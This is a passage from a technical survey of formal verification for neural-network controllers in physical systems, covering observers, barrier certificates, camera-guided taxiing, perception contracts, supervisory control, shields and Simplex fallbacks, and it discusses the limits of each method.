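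Learned barrier functions need the same final check. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats a trained barrier as a candidate and searches for a part of the state space where a verifier can certify it. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) checks samples instead, which gives a statistical guarantee. Its bound grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also needs an upper limit on how sharply the loop's next state can vary with its current one. The paper suggests estimating this limit from sampled pairs of states as one option, but finite data cannot confirm it, and the stated confidence depends on it.

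### Controllers that must estimate the state

The certificates so far assume that the controller knows the state exactly. Most controllers receive only sensor readings, and an observer estimates the state from them. It runs a copy of the plant's equations and corrects its estimate x̂ according to the gap between the predicted and actual readings. For a linear plant with correction matrix L and feedback u = −Kx̂, the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

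x(k+1) = (A − BK)x(k) + BK e(k)

e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k)

The error evolves independently of the state and of K. The eigenvalues of the whole loop are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. An engineer can therefore design a stable controller and a stable observer separately and know that the combination is stable, a result called the separation principle.

It fails for nonlinear plants in general. Consider

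x′ = −x + x²(s + u), s′ = −s

where no sensor measures s. A controller that knew s could apply u = −s, which leaves x′ = −x, and x would go to zero from any start. An observer that simply runs ŝ′ = −ŝ also works, because its error e = s − ŝ decays to zero. Connecting them with u = −ŝ gives

x′ = −x + x²e

If x and e both start at 1, the loop converges. If x starts at 3 and e at 1, x grows without limit within 0.55 time units, before the estimate has improved enough to prevent it. The loop converges when the product of the two starting values is below 2 and diverges when it is above 2. The region of attraction is therefore a set of pairs (x, e), and separate proofs for the controller and the observer would not reveal this divergence.

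Yang and colleagues therefore make V a function of both the plant's state and the estimation error. Their observer replaces L with a neural network built so that a correct estimate stays correct, and their controller receives the raw reading as well as the estimate. They describe the results as the first formally verified neural controllers with neural observers for general nonlinear plants.

One plant is a pendulum that must balance upright. The sensor reads only the angle, and the motor's torque is at most a third of gravity's largest torque on the pendulum. The other is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must stay a metre above the ground, using six lidar distance readings. The proof for the quadrotor has eight variables: its height and tilt, their rates of change, and the estimation errors in all four.

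Shi and colleagues repeated these experiments with their own training method. Each percentage below is the certified volume they report divided by the volume of the box they searched.

| Plant | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known, weaker motor | 2 | 33%, 25 s | 79%, 2.2 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 27%, 94 s | 52%, 5.3 s |
| Cart-pole, full state known | 4 | no result | 8%, 2.7 s |
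| Quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 hours | 1%, 49 s |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.1%, 0.8 hours |

The times cover verification only. Shi and colleagues' times are also shorter because the verifier uses subregions saved during training, which took two hours for the lidar quadrotor. Without those subregions, the verifier had not finished the quadrotor proof after 12 hours.

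For the lidar quadrotor, the certified volume grew by a factor of 164. In eight dimensions, that is equivalent to making the region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The box is small, allowing the height to vary by only 10 centimetres either way, but the verifier still had to examine 2.7 billion subregions to complete the proof, compared with 134,000 for the pendulum with only an angle sensor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has been tried only on plants with few state variables.

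These proofs also assume that the model is exact and the readings are noise-free, so only the starting state and the starting estimate are uncertain. Lidar readings, unlike camera images, can be computed from height and tilt with a short formula that the verifier can bound.

The quadrotor networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes versions with and without the observer. Its instances cover randomly chosen parts of the original box, so a tool that solves them all has not necessarily proved the controller stable.

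*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) certifies observers that estimate disturbances as well as the state. The method first trains the network on sampled states, then fine-tunes it until it satisfies matrix inequalities that imply the observer is globally stable. The experiments include a model of the X-29 aircraft, and training this way was much faster than imposing the inequalities from the start. This is progress on the observer, but the example with x and s shows why a nonlinear loop would still need a joint proof.

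### Polynomial proofs and the one-neuron result

Instead of dividing the state space into boxes, one can look for V by algebra. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe the plant and the network by polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

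h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0

A solver then looks for a V such that V and its decrease can both be written using sums of squares, which are never negative. Earlier work applied this approach to networks with up to several hundred neurons.

The activation function tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so the method has to use a looser description. A simple one requires h to be between −1 and 1 and h(z − h) to be at least 0. But h = 0 meets these conditions for every z, so as far as the proof is concerned, a one-neuron controller might do nothing at all. With this description alone, the method can never certify a plant that needs such a controller to be stable. Tighter descriptions reduce the problem, and Detailleur and colleagues avoid it by replacing tanh with

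cz/√(1 + (cz)²), with c = 1.171

which has nearly the same shape and an exact polynomial description. They also extend the method to networks with memory by adding the network's internal state to the plant's.

Better descriptions cannot make every case easy. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron. The number of neurons made a ReLU network's outputs hard to bound, but with one neuron the difficulty must have another source, such as the number of state variables in the plant. So unless P = NP, any sound method that is always fast will fail to certify some stable loops, even when the network has one neuron.

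### Docking a spacecraft

Some tasks need both safety and progress. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two in a "reach-while-avoid" certificate. For thresholds β < α and a fixed amount ε > 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
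- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V can then never rise from β to α, so the system avoids the unsafe states. If V also has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the system must reach the goal. For example, if V is never negative, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the system reaches the goal within 100 steps. A verifier needs to check only one step, whereas unrolling the loop would require a copy of the network for every step.

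Mandal and colleagues make V easier to train by fixing its value in advance on the goal and on the unsafe states. The second condition then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn V on the remaining states. For larger problems, they train a sequence of certificates and verify them jointly.

The case study is a docking problem in which the speed limit drops as the spacecraft gets closer to its target. No tool could fully solve this kind of problem in the 2026 reachability competition. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues simplified the original problem by reducing the starting radius from 150 metres to 5, cutting each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replacing tanh with ReLU. The certificate approach then produced a provably safe controller.

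A separate proof used k-induction, which checks sequences of k steps from an arbitrary state, to show that the spacecraft reaches its goal. Several reachability methods were tried on the same problem, and none gave a guarantee. The simplifications matter when judging this success, because the circle with a radius of 5 metres has 1/900 of the area of the original.

### When no certificate is found

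A failed search does not show that the loop is unstable or unsafe, because a counterexample refutes only a candidate V. For the cart, p² + v² fails because it rises at one state, but the cart converges under the same controller.

Under mild conditions, a stable loop has a Lyapunov function V, and Zubov's theorem describes one that covers the whole region of attraction. A search can still fail because the chosen form of V is too simple to represent such a function, training misses it, or the verifier runs out of time before confirming it. The loop may also be unstable, and a failed search is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The result should therefore be reported as "unknown", with no guarantee for that region. Shi and colleagues suggest further training when verification fails, but warn that the method may fail for systems with too many state variables.

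The same applies to states outside a certified region. The lidar quadrotor may well recover from many states in the other 99.9 per cent of its box. Showing that it does not recover from a given state would take either a trajectory from that state that fails or an argument that no controller could recover, like the one for a car travelling at 20 metres per second with less than 40 metres to stop.

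## Controllers that act on camera images and other partial observations

The proof for the lidar quadrotor relied on a short formula that computes each reading from the aircraft's height and tilt. Camera images have no such formula, and they may not contain the information the controller needs.

### When two situations look the same

Suppose an aircraft steers by camera while taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway 20 metres wide, and snow hides the centreline and both edges. The pictures are the same whether the aircraft is 8 metres left of the centre and pointing 10 degrees to the left, or 8 metres right of the centre and pointing 10 degrees to the right. To stay on the runway, it must turn right in the first case and left in the second. A controller that receives the same pictures issues the same commands, so it fails in at least one case.

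No clever sequence of turns avoids this. Let φ be the angle through which both aircraft have turned. The sideways distance between them starts at 16 metres and grows, in metres per second, by

5 sin(φ + 10°) − 5 sin(φ − 10°) = 10 cos φ sin 10°

This is at least 0.87 unless the aircraft turn by more than 60 degrees. They are therefore more than 20 metres apart after 4.6 seconds, and at least one has left the runway.

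In general, suppose two states produce the same observations whenever they receive the same commands, and no single sequence of commands is safe from both. Then no controller acting on those observations is safe from both. As with the two carts that had only velocity sensors, the sensor causes this limit, and verifying the network does not remove it. Choosing commands at random helps little. Each sequence fails from at least one of the two states, so the probabilities of staying safe from each state add up to at most 1.

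Both conditions matter. If the aircraft passed a visible marking a few seconds earlier, a controller with a memory could distinguish the two situations. If the controller can brake, stopping is safe in both, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Linear observability covers only whether states can be distinguished, but safety depends on whether they need different commands. When they do, the remedy is another sensor, such as satellite positioning, or a specification that excludes snow.

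### Why pictures are hard to specify

A specification for a camera-guided controller must define which images the camera might take. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a common type of vision network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Only a tiny fraction of them look like a road, and nobody has a formula that identifies them. Lane markings can look very different depending on the light, the road surface and the colour of the paint.

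The sets used to check local robustness, in which every pixel may change by a small amount, do not describe weather or lighting. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with the tarmac at 0.4 and a painted line at 0.6. A shadow that dims everything by a quarter lowers the line to 0.45, so a set that includes the shadow must allow each pixel to change by up to 0.15. Changes of 0.1 are enough to turn both line and tarmac the same grey, 0.5, so the set also contains a picture with no line, the same problem as with snow. Glare or a raindrop on the lens can change some pixels from nearly black to nearly white, and a set that allows this for every pixel contains every possible picture.

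When the surroundings are a computer model, a formula can give the camera image from the camera's position. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds a scene from triangles and computes the image from any camera position. The method groups positions that produce identical images and follows each group through the control loop. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour, and real streets contain far more detail.

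Researchers have therefore looked for simpler substitutes for the camera:

| Substitute | What engineers supply | What the analysis gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative network | pictures labelled with the true state | safe starting states | the network can draw every picture the camera will take |
| Perception contract | measured errors in the estimated state | safety whenever the errors obey the contract | the errors do obey it in use |
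| Probabilistic abstraction | how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake | a probability of meeting the requirement | the test data match the operating conditions |
| Worst-case reachability | a fixed limit on each error | safe starting states for a set time | no error exceeds its limit |

### A network that draws the runway

Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained this network as a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images.

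The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent everything else affecting the view, such as which part of a dashed centreline is visible. It produces an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image, which the controller takes as input. Connecting the two networks gives a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128, small enough for existing closed-loop verification methods.

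The test case was a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and covered one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering commands over every image the generator could produce there, then used these bounds to run reachability analysis from cell to cell.

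The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway. The analysis proved this for starting positions across the whole width, provided the heading error was fairly small. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards, which may not have room to turn back. The second property was that the aircraft moves towards the centre. The analysis showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays in that region. This second result does not rule out the aircraft crossing the edge first, because it includes aircraft that start at the very edge and point outwards.

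Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce exactly. With four inputs, its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and slight noise on one pixel will usually move an image off that surface. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest one the generator could produce. This distance is useful for comparing generators, and one that had stopped producing the centreline's dashes scored poorly. But the proofs don't extend to a training image even when the distance is short, because the controller's output can change over that distance.

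Katz and colleagues also narrowed the set of pictures. The generator produced unrealistic ones when its two extra inputs were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the combinations. They report that this hardly affected the distances. All the pictures used for training and checking came from the simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover rain, glare or a real runway.

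### Contracts on the perception error

In many camera-guided systems, a perception network estimates the state and a separate, simpler controller acts on the estimate. A perception contract sets a limit on the estimate's error, and this limit can vary across the state space.

Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane and must stay within 1 metre of it. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by half the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong by ε, the next position is

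x − 0.5(x + ε) = 0.5x − 0.5ε

which is within 1 metre of the centre for certain if |ε| ≤ 2 − |x|. At the centre of the lane, an error of 2 metres is harmless, while at the edge the limit is 1 metre. A single limit for the whole lane would have to be 1 metre. It would reject a network that is wrong by up to 1.5 metres near the centre but accurate near the edges, although the vehicle would be safe with it.

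Once there is a contract, engineers can leave the camera and the perception network out of the proof and use ordinary control theory. They must still show that the network satisfies the contract. Mitra and colleagues point out that no neural network verifier can prove this, because the contract refers to the vehicle's true position and the network receives only an image. Engineers instead have to compare the network's estimates with known positions, which are easy to obtain in a simulator but expensive to obtain on a real road.

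Some of this work uses an optimiser to select, from the contracts that make the system safe, the one that the recorded errors satisfy most often. The system is then proven safe as long as the contract holds, but some recorded errors may still violate it. Hsieh uses this kind of approach for a lane-tracking vehicle, a robot that follows rows of corn and a formation of drones, and checks the perception networks in the simulators Gazebo and AirSim.

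Contracts can also help find the conditions under which a system is safe. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the contract holds and the safety proof succeeds. Mitra and colleagues report that this procedure found safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. The result depends on how well the simulated light matches real light.

### Measured mistakes as probabilities

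Some classifiers occasionally make mistakes that exceed any useful limit a contract could set on errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) treats such mistakes as random events with known rates. Its method, DeepDECS, designs a controller that meets its requirements with a calculated probability.

In one of the two case studies, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either waits or goes ahead. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9. The network's inputs are five numbers, such as the other machine's distance and speed, so the study does not test a network that takes camera images.

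DeepDECS counts the network's mistakes on test data and separates the predictions that pass a run-time check from those that fail it. In the following example, a prediction passes if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8:

| True situation | Passed: "collision" | Passed: "clear" | Failed: "collision" | Failed: "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
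| Not on a collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Calinescu and colleagues call predictions that pass "verified", but this does not mean proved correct, since 180 of them missed a collision course. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the probability of that outcome. (The paper's worked example divides by smaller totals, contrary to its own formula, so its probabilities for each row add up to 2.)

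These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model that lists the possible situations and the chance of moving from each to the next. In the robot's model, another machine is nearby 80 per cent of the time, and a quarter of those encounters are on a collision course. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, it avoids one on 97.2 per cent of trips between waypoints and waits an average of 0.46 times per trip. If it also waits when a "clear" prediction fails the check, these figures rise to 98.8 per cent and 0.81. DeepDECS searches for the best compromises between safety and time.

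Calinescu and colleagues also prove a probabilistic result related to the runway argument. If two true situations can produce the same prediction and the same check result, some behaviour that is possible with perfect perception becomes impossible. Here, an actual collision course can produce any of the four outcomes in the table. A robot that must wait on every collision course therefore has to wait after every outcome, and can never go ahead while another machine is nearby.

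The calculation treats each new prediction as independent of earlier ones, although mistakes often persist. If the network misjudges a slow machine because of how it moves, it may make the same mistake when it looks again a few seconds later. Mitra and colleagues note that many methods have this limitation because they treat each observation separately.

DeepDECS also assumes that the test data represent the conditions the robot will meet. The robot's data came from a two-dimensional simulator with circular machines. The data for the second case study, which monitors how attentive a driver is, came from people in a driving simulator. Calinescu and colleagues warn that if a vision system's test data come from summer, the guarantee may fail in winter, when snow changes the landscape. Their method doesn't detect such a change by itself.

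### The worst error at every moment

One can assume that errors are always as harmful as their limits allow, instead of assigning them probabilities. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this with a value function V. For each starting state, V is the smallest margin to failure on the worst trajectory. For a taxiing aircraft, the margin is its distance from the runway's edge, so a starting state is safe if V is positive.

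The Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives V by working backwards from the end of the time span. In its usual form, the controller knows the true state and picks the best command, which a camera-guided controller can't do. Lin and colleagues fix the controller in advance and let an imaginary opponent choose the perception errors. At each state, the opponent picks the errors that lower V fastest:

minimum over e of ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x + e))

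Here e is the perception error, π is the controller, and f is the plant's rate of change. This minimum can be computed exactly for a simple controller. For a neural network, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the commands that the errors could cause. This keeps the result sound but may enlarge the unsafe set.

Lin and colleagues applied this to camera-guided taxiing on a runway 20 metres wide. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and must stay on the runway for 20 seconds. They took the error limits from the perception network's errors on a test set of X-Plane images. The aircraft is safe from that start when the limits are wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of those errors, but not when they cover 99.7 per cent. At the wider limits, the method found other controller settings that keep the aircraft safe.

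The proof does not cover 0.32 per cent of the test errors. At ten pictures per second, the controller would use 200 pictures in 20 seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 stayed within the limits would be about 53 per cent. Exceeding a limit once is unlikely to push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer applies to that run. Turning such percentages into a guarantee for a whole run requires separate statistical methods. The pictures are again simulated, and the solver adds numerical error because it computes V on a grid with points about 22 centimetres apart across the runway.

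The second case study is a lunar rover that drives in the dark to save energy. The error in its position estimate grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover could safely drive without them. They also simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each state on the grid, but the simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. The computed safe driving times depend on the assumed rate of error growth.

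The method is also less conservative than the reachability tool NNV on a simplified rover problem. NNV's unsafe sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, partly because NNV enclosed the set in a box at every step. The method's disadvantage is the size of its grid, which already has 100 million points for the rover's three state variables and time.

### A racing car that cannot see the next corner

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, verified a simulated model racing car that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The car receives 21 distances, each up to 5 metres, and no direct measurement of its position or speed. It must not hit the walls on any track made from five kinds of segment, which are straights, left and right 90-degree turns, and left and right 120-degree turns.

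Verifying every possible track from start to finish is impossible, so the proof treats each segment separately. For each kind of segment, it shows that a car starting in a certain entry region reaches a certain exit region without crashing. It then shows that each exit region fits inside the entry region of every kind of segment that could follow. By induction, the car can complete any sequence of segments.

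Because the car doesn't know which segment comes next, Ivanov and colleagues trained a mode predictor, a network that guesses the segment type from the lidar readings and selects a steering network. The guess is sometimes wrong. If the corner of a sharp turn is more than 5 metres away, the readings are the same as on a straight. Unlike the two aircraft in the snow, the car does not yet need different commands in the two cases, because it can drive straight until the corner comes within range. The proof covers the predictor and the steering networks together, so it does not assume that the guesses are correct.

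The approach also made training easier. None of the single networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained on an example track completed a lap safely, but the combined controller did. Verification still required about 36,500 hours of runs on an 80-core machine, with 1,000 runs for each of the four kinds of turn and an average of 6 to 12 hours per run. The neural networks accounted for only about 5 per cent of that time. Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of which wall each laser beam might hit.

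The guarantee also depends on smooth walls and noise-free readings. Real lidar beams can reflect off a surface and return a false distance. Mitra and colleagues describe later work, on the same kind of car, that learned a noise model from real-world data and included it in the verification. This brings the proof closer to a physical car only to the extent that the model matches the sensor's noise on the track.

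## Supervisors and monitors around an unverified controller

A proof about a learned controller, like the one for the lidar racing car, applies only to the exact networks verified. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and add a supervisor, a component that permits, blocks or replaces the network's commands. The safety proof then covers the supervisor and the plant, and it holds for any command the network proposes, even after retraining. But the supervisor must be able to prevent every violation, and it needs enough information to act before a violation becomes unavoidable.

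### When a supervisor exists

Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) describes a plant by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "machine starts, machine breaks down". The set of these sequences is L. A supervisor follows the events as they happen and can disable some of them, called controllable events. It can't disable uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown, or force any event to happen. A specification K is the set of sequences the engineers want to allow.

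K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside it. Write sσ for the sequence s followed by the event σ. Then for every s in K and every uncontrollable σ,

if sσ is in L, then sσ is in K

Controllability in supervisory control theory is a property of a specification, not of the plant as in Kalman's definition, so one plant can have both controllable and uncontrollable specifications.

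Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) deals with events that no sensor reports. Let L be the set of event sequences the system can generate, K the subset that the specification allows, and P(s) the sequence s with the unreported events deleted. K is observable if sequences that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions. That is, if s and s' are both in K and P(s) = P(s'), there is no event σ for which sσ is in K while s'σ is in L but outside K.

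Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* states the theorem for a nonempty part K of L that contains every beginning of each of its sequences. A supervisor that allows exactly the sequences in K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable. Both conditions are necessary because no supervisor can stop an uncontrollable event or respond differently to histories that look the same. To show that they are sufficient, let the supervisor enable a controllable event whenever K allows it after at least one history that fits the observations. Observability then guarantees that the event does not leave K after any of the other histories that fit.

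This theorem doesn't guarantee that the plant completes any task. Suppose the engineers mark some event sequences as completed tasks and want every run to be able to finish one. When all events are reported, a supervisor can achieve exactly a chosen set of completed tasks, without the plant getting stuck, if the set meets two conditions. It must be controllable, and if a sequence in the set begins with a shorter completed task, the set must contain that shorter task too.

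The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the sensors or the commands. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) replaces both conditions with versions that allow for such tampering.

### A robot behind a door

A robot works in a room with one door. At the start the door is locked, the room is empty and the robot is idle. The supervisor can disable "unlock", "lock" and "start", but not "finish", "person enters" or "person leaves". A person can enter only while the door is unlocked, but can leave at any time, and there is never more than one person inside.

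Suppose the specification is that the robot never runs while someone is in the room. The sequence "unlock, start" satisfies it, but "person enters" can come next, and the supervisor can't block that event. The specification is therefore not controllable.

A designer can repair an uncontrollable specification by removing every sequence after which uncontrollable events alone could cause a violation. Under the stricter rule that remains, the robot starts only when the door is locked and the room is empty, and the door stays locked until the robot finishes. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every specification has a largest controllable part, and their algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the number of states. That part can still be useless. If the door had no lock, for example, the robot would never be allowed to start.

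An emergency stop would help in that case, but the classical theory doesn't cover it, because stopping the robot means forcing an event. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) extends the theory to supervisors that can force events. The specification would still have to change, since the robot is already running when the person comes in. The new specification might require the robot to stop before the person can reach it.

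Without the door sensor, nothing reports people entering or leaving, so the supervisor cannot distinguish the histories "unlock, lock" and "unlock, person enters, lock". The stricter rule requires it to allow "start" after the first and block it after the second, so the rule is not observable. With the remaining sensors, the best repair is to block "start" permanently once the door has been unlocked. A better solution is to add a motion detector that reports "room empty" after the door locks. The supervisor then allows "start" only after that report, which remains true as long as the door stays locked.

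A specification that is not observable may have no single largest observable part. Ramadge and Wonham therefore use a stricter condition, normality, under which one can always tell from the observations alone whether the plant is still within the specification. A largest controllable and normal part always exists. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, propose another condition that is stricter than observability and for which a largest part exists.

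Missing sensors also reduce performance. In an example by Ramadge and Wonham, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections, and no detector reports one of the crossings between sections. To rule out a collision, the supervisor keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section.

### Shields for learned agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a supervisor that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, often during training as well as in use. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car approaching a stop sign at distance d with speed v. The agent may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

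2ad ≥ v² + (a + c)(cT² + 2Tv)

where a is the braking rate, c the acceleration and T the longest time between decisions. This is the stopping condition v² ≤ 2ad from the braking-car example, applied to the position and speed the car would have after accelerating for time T. At 20 metres per second, with a = 5, c = 2 and T = 0.1, the shield blocks acceleration once the car is within 42.8 metres of the sign. Full braking needs 40 metres.

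If the sensors do not reveal the whole state, the shield can keep a list of all states that fit the observations so far and allow only actions that are safe from every state on the list. In the room without a door sensor, the list after "unlock, lock" contains both an empty and an occupied room, so the shield blocks "start". A plant with 20 states has about a million possible lists. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the work by treating the safety requirements in parts. The paper reports that its agents remained safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle, and that they earned more reward.

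A shield that intervenes often will usually hurt performance, so ideally the agent would learn to avoid the actions it blocks. Fulton and colleagues tried penalising the agent for proposing such actions in the video game Road Runner, but it performed worse and did not learn to stay away from unsafe states. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes basing the reward on the margin of safety, so that it reflects how close each action came to the limit. This gives the agent more information than a fixed penalty, but the paper is a research outline and does not test whether the approach avoids the problem Fulton and colleagues found.

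### Switching to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture pairs the unverified controller with a simpler, verified fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller has no guarantee, the fallback must stabilise the plant and keep it safe, and a decision module switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback need not do the same job as the network. For a delivery robot, it might only return to the planned path or stop.

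The safety argument depends on a set of states from which the fallback is proven to recover without a violation. Before each control period, the decision module predicts where the network's command would take the plant. If the predicted state is in the set, and the motion up to that point is safe, the network keeps control. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the plant is still inside the set. By induction the plant never leaves the set, provided it starts there and the predictions are correct.

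Switching back and forth between two controllers can destabilize a plant that either one would stabilize alone. Suppose a plant has two state variables, and one controller takes the state (p, q) to (2q, 0) while the other takes it to (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings the plant to zero within two steps. If they alternate, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (4, 0) and keep growing without limit. Designers therefore usually return control to the network only when the state is well inside the safe set.

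The fallback also has to run when the network's computer fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the network and the safety functions on the same chip but separate them with a hypervisor, software that runs isolated virtual machines. The network runs under Linux, while the fallback and monitor run in a protected part of the system with predictable timing. If the network's command arrives late, the fallback can supply one instead. They built the system for a pendulum and a wheeled rover, and report that it coped with the learned component's unsafe behaviour in both.

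Slowing down, a common fallback, isn't always safe. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous car whose safety system braked when the car strayed from its path and came close to an obstacle. Another component limited how quickly the wheels could steer at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, braking tightened the steering limit, which made the car stray further and triggered more braking. The car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection even though each component worked as intended.

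### How much warning a real robot needed

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex system on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They used reachability analysis to find the set of positions and headings from which each of two fallback controllers recovers. These sets depend on how sharply the path curves, so they computed a separate one for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module uses only the states that are safe for every curvature the robot may soon meet.

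In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control period ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough. Jäger and colleagues reversed the robot's steering command for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. They then repeated the fault on circular paths in Gazebo, a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the physical robot:

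| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, Gazebo | Largest deviation, robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The counts of interventions and violations are totals over three paths and three choices of fallback. With the shortest look-ahead, the robot broke the limit in more than half of the interventions, although the proof shows that this look-ahead is sufficient. The proof is correct for its equations, but they leave out wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot was often beyond recovery by the time the fallback took over.

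Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead's extra margin by testing, not by proof. Seventy interventions without a violation are encouraging, but a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent would be compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence, even if all interventions were alike and independent. To remedy this, they suggest including slip and motor delay in the offline proof.

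Performance also suffered. At the longest look-ahead, the faster of the two fallbacks kept control for an average of 12.7 seconds per intervention on the tightest circle, compared with 2 seconds on the widest. The module used little of the 50-millisecond control period, averaging 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions and taking 4.13 milliseconds at most.

All those faults were artificial errors in a conventional controller. Jäger and colleagues also tested a neural network trained to drive on recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback intervened three times in total, for about a second each, not counting activations at the start and end of the route. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These runs are good evidence that the supervisor rarely interfered with the network, but because the network drove well,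 they are weaker evidence that the supervisor can protect the robot when a network drives badly.

### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A safety filter corrects the network's command instead of handing control to another controller. At every step, it looks for the command closest to the network's that satisfies a barrier condition. For the braking car, with the barrier function 2ad − v² and α = 1 per second, the filter requires a braking rate of at least

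a − (2ad − v²)/(2v)

At 20 metres per second, with a = 5, the filter requires no braking at 60 metres from the obstacle, 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres, and full braking at 40 metres. If the network already brakes hard enough, the filter doesn't change its command.

Finding the closest command is a standard optimisation problem when the command enters the plant's equations linearly. For other plants it is much harder, and Jäger and colleagues warn that the solver may not finish in time. They also note that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

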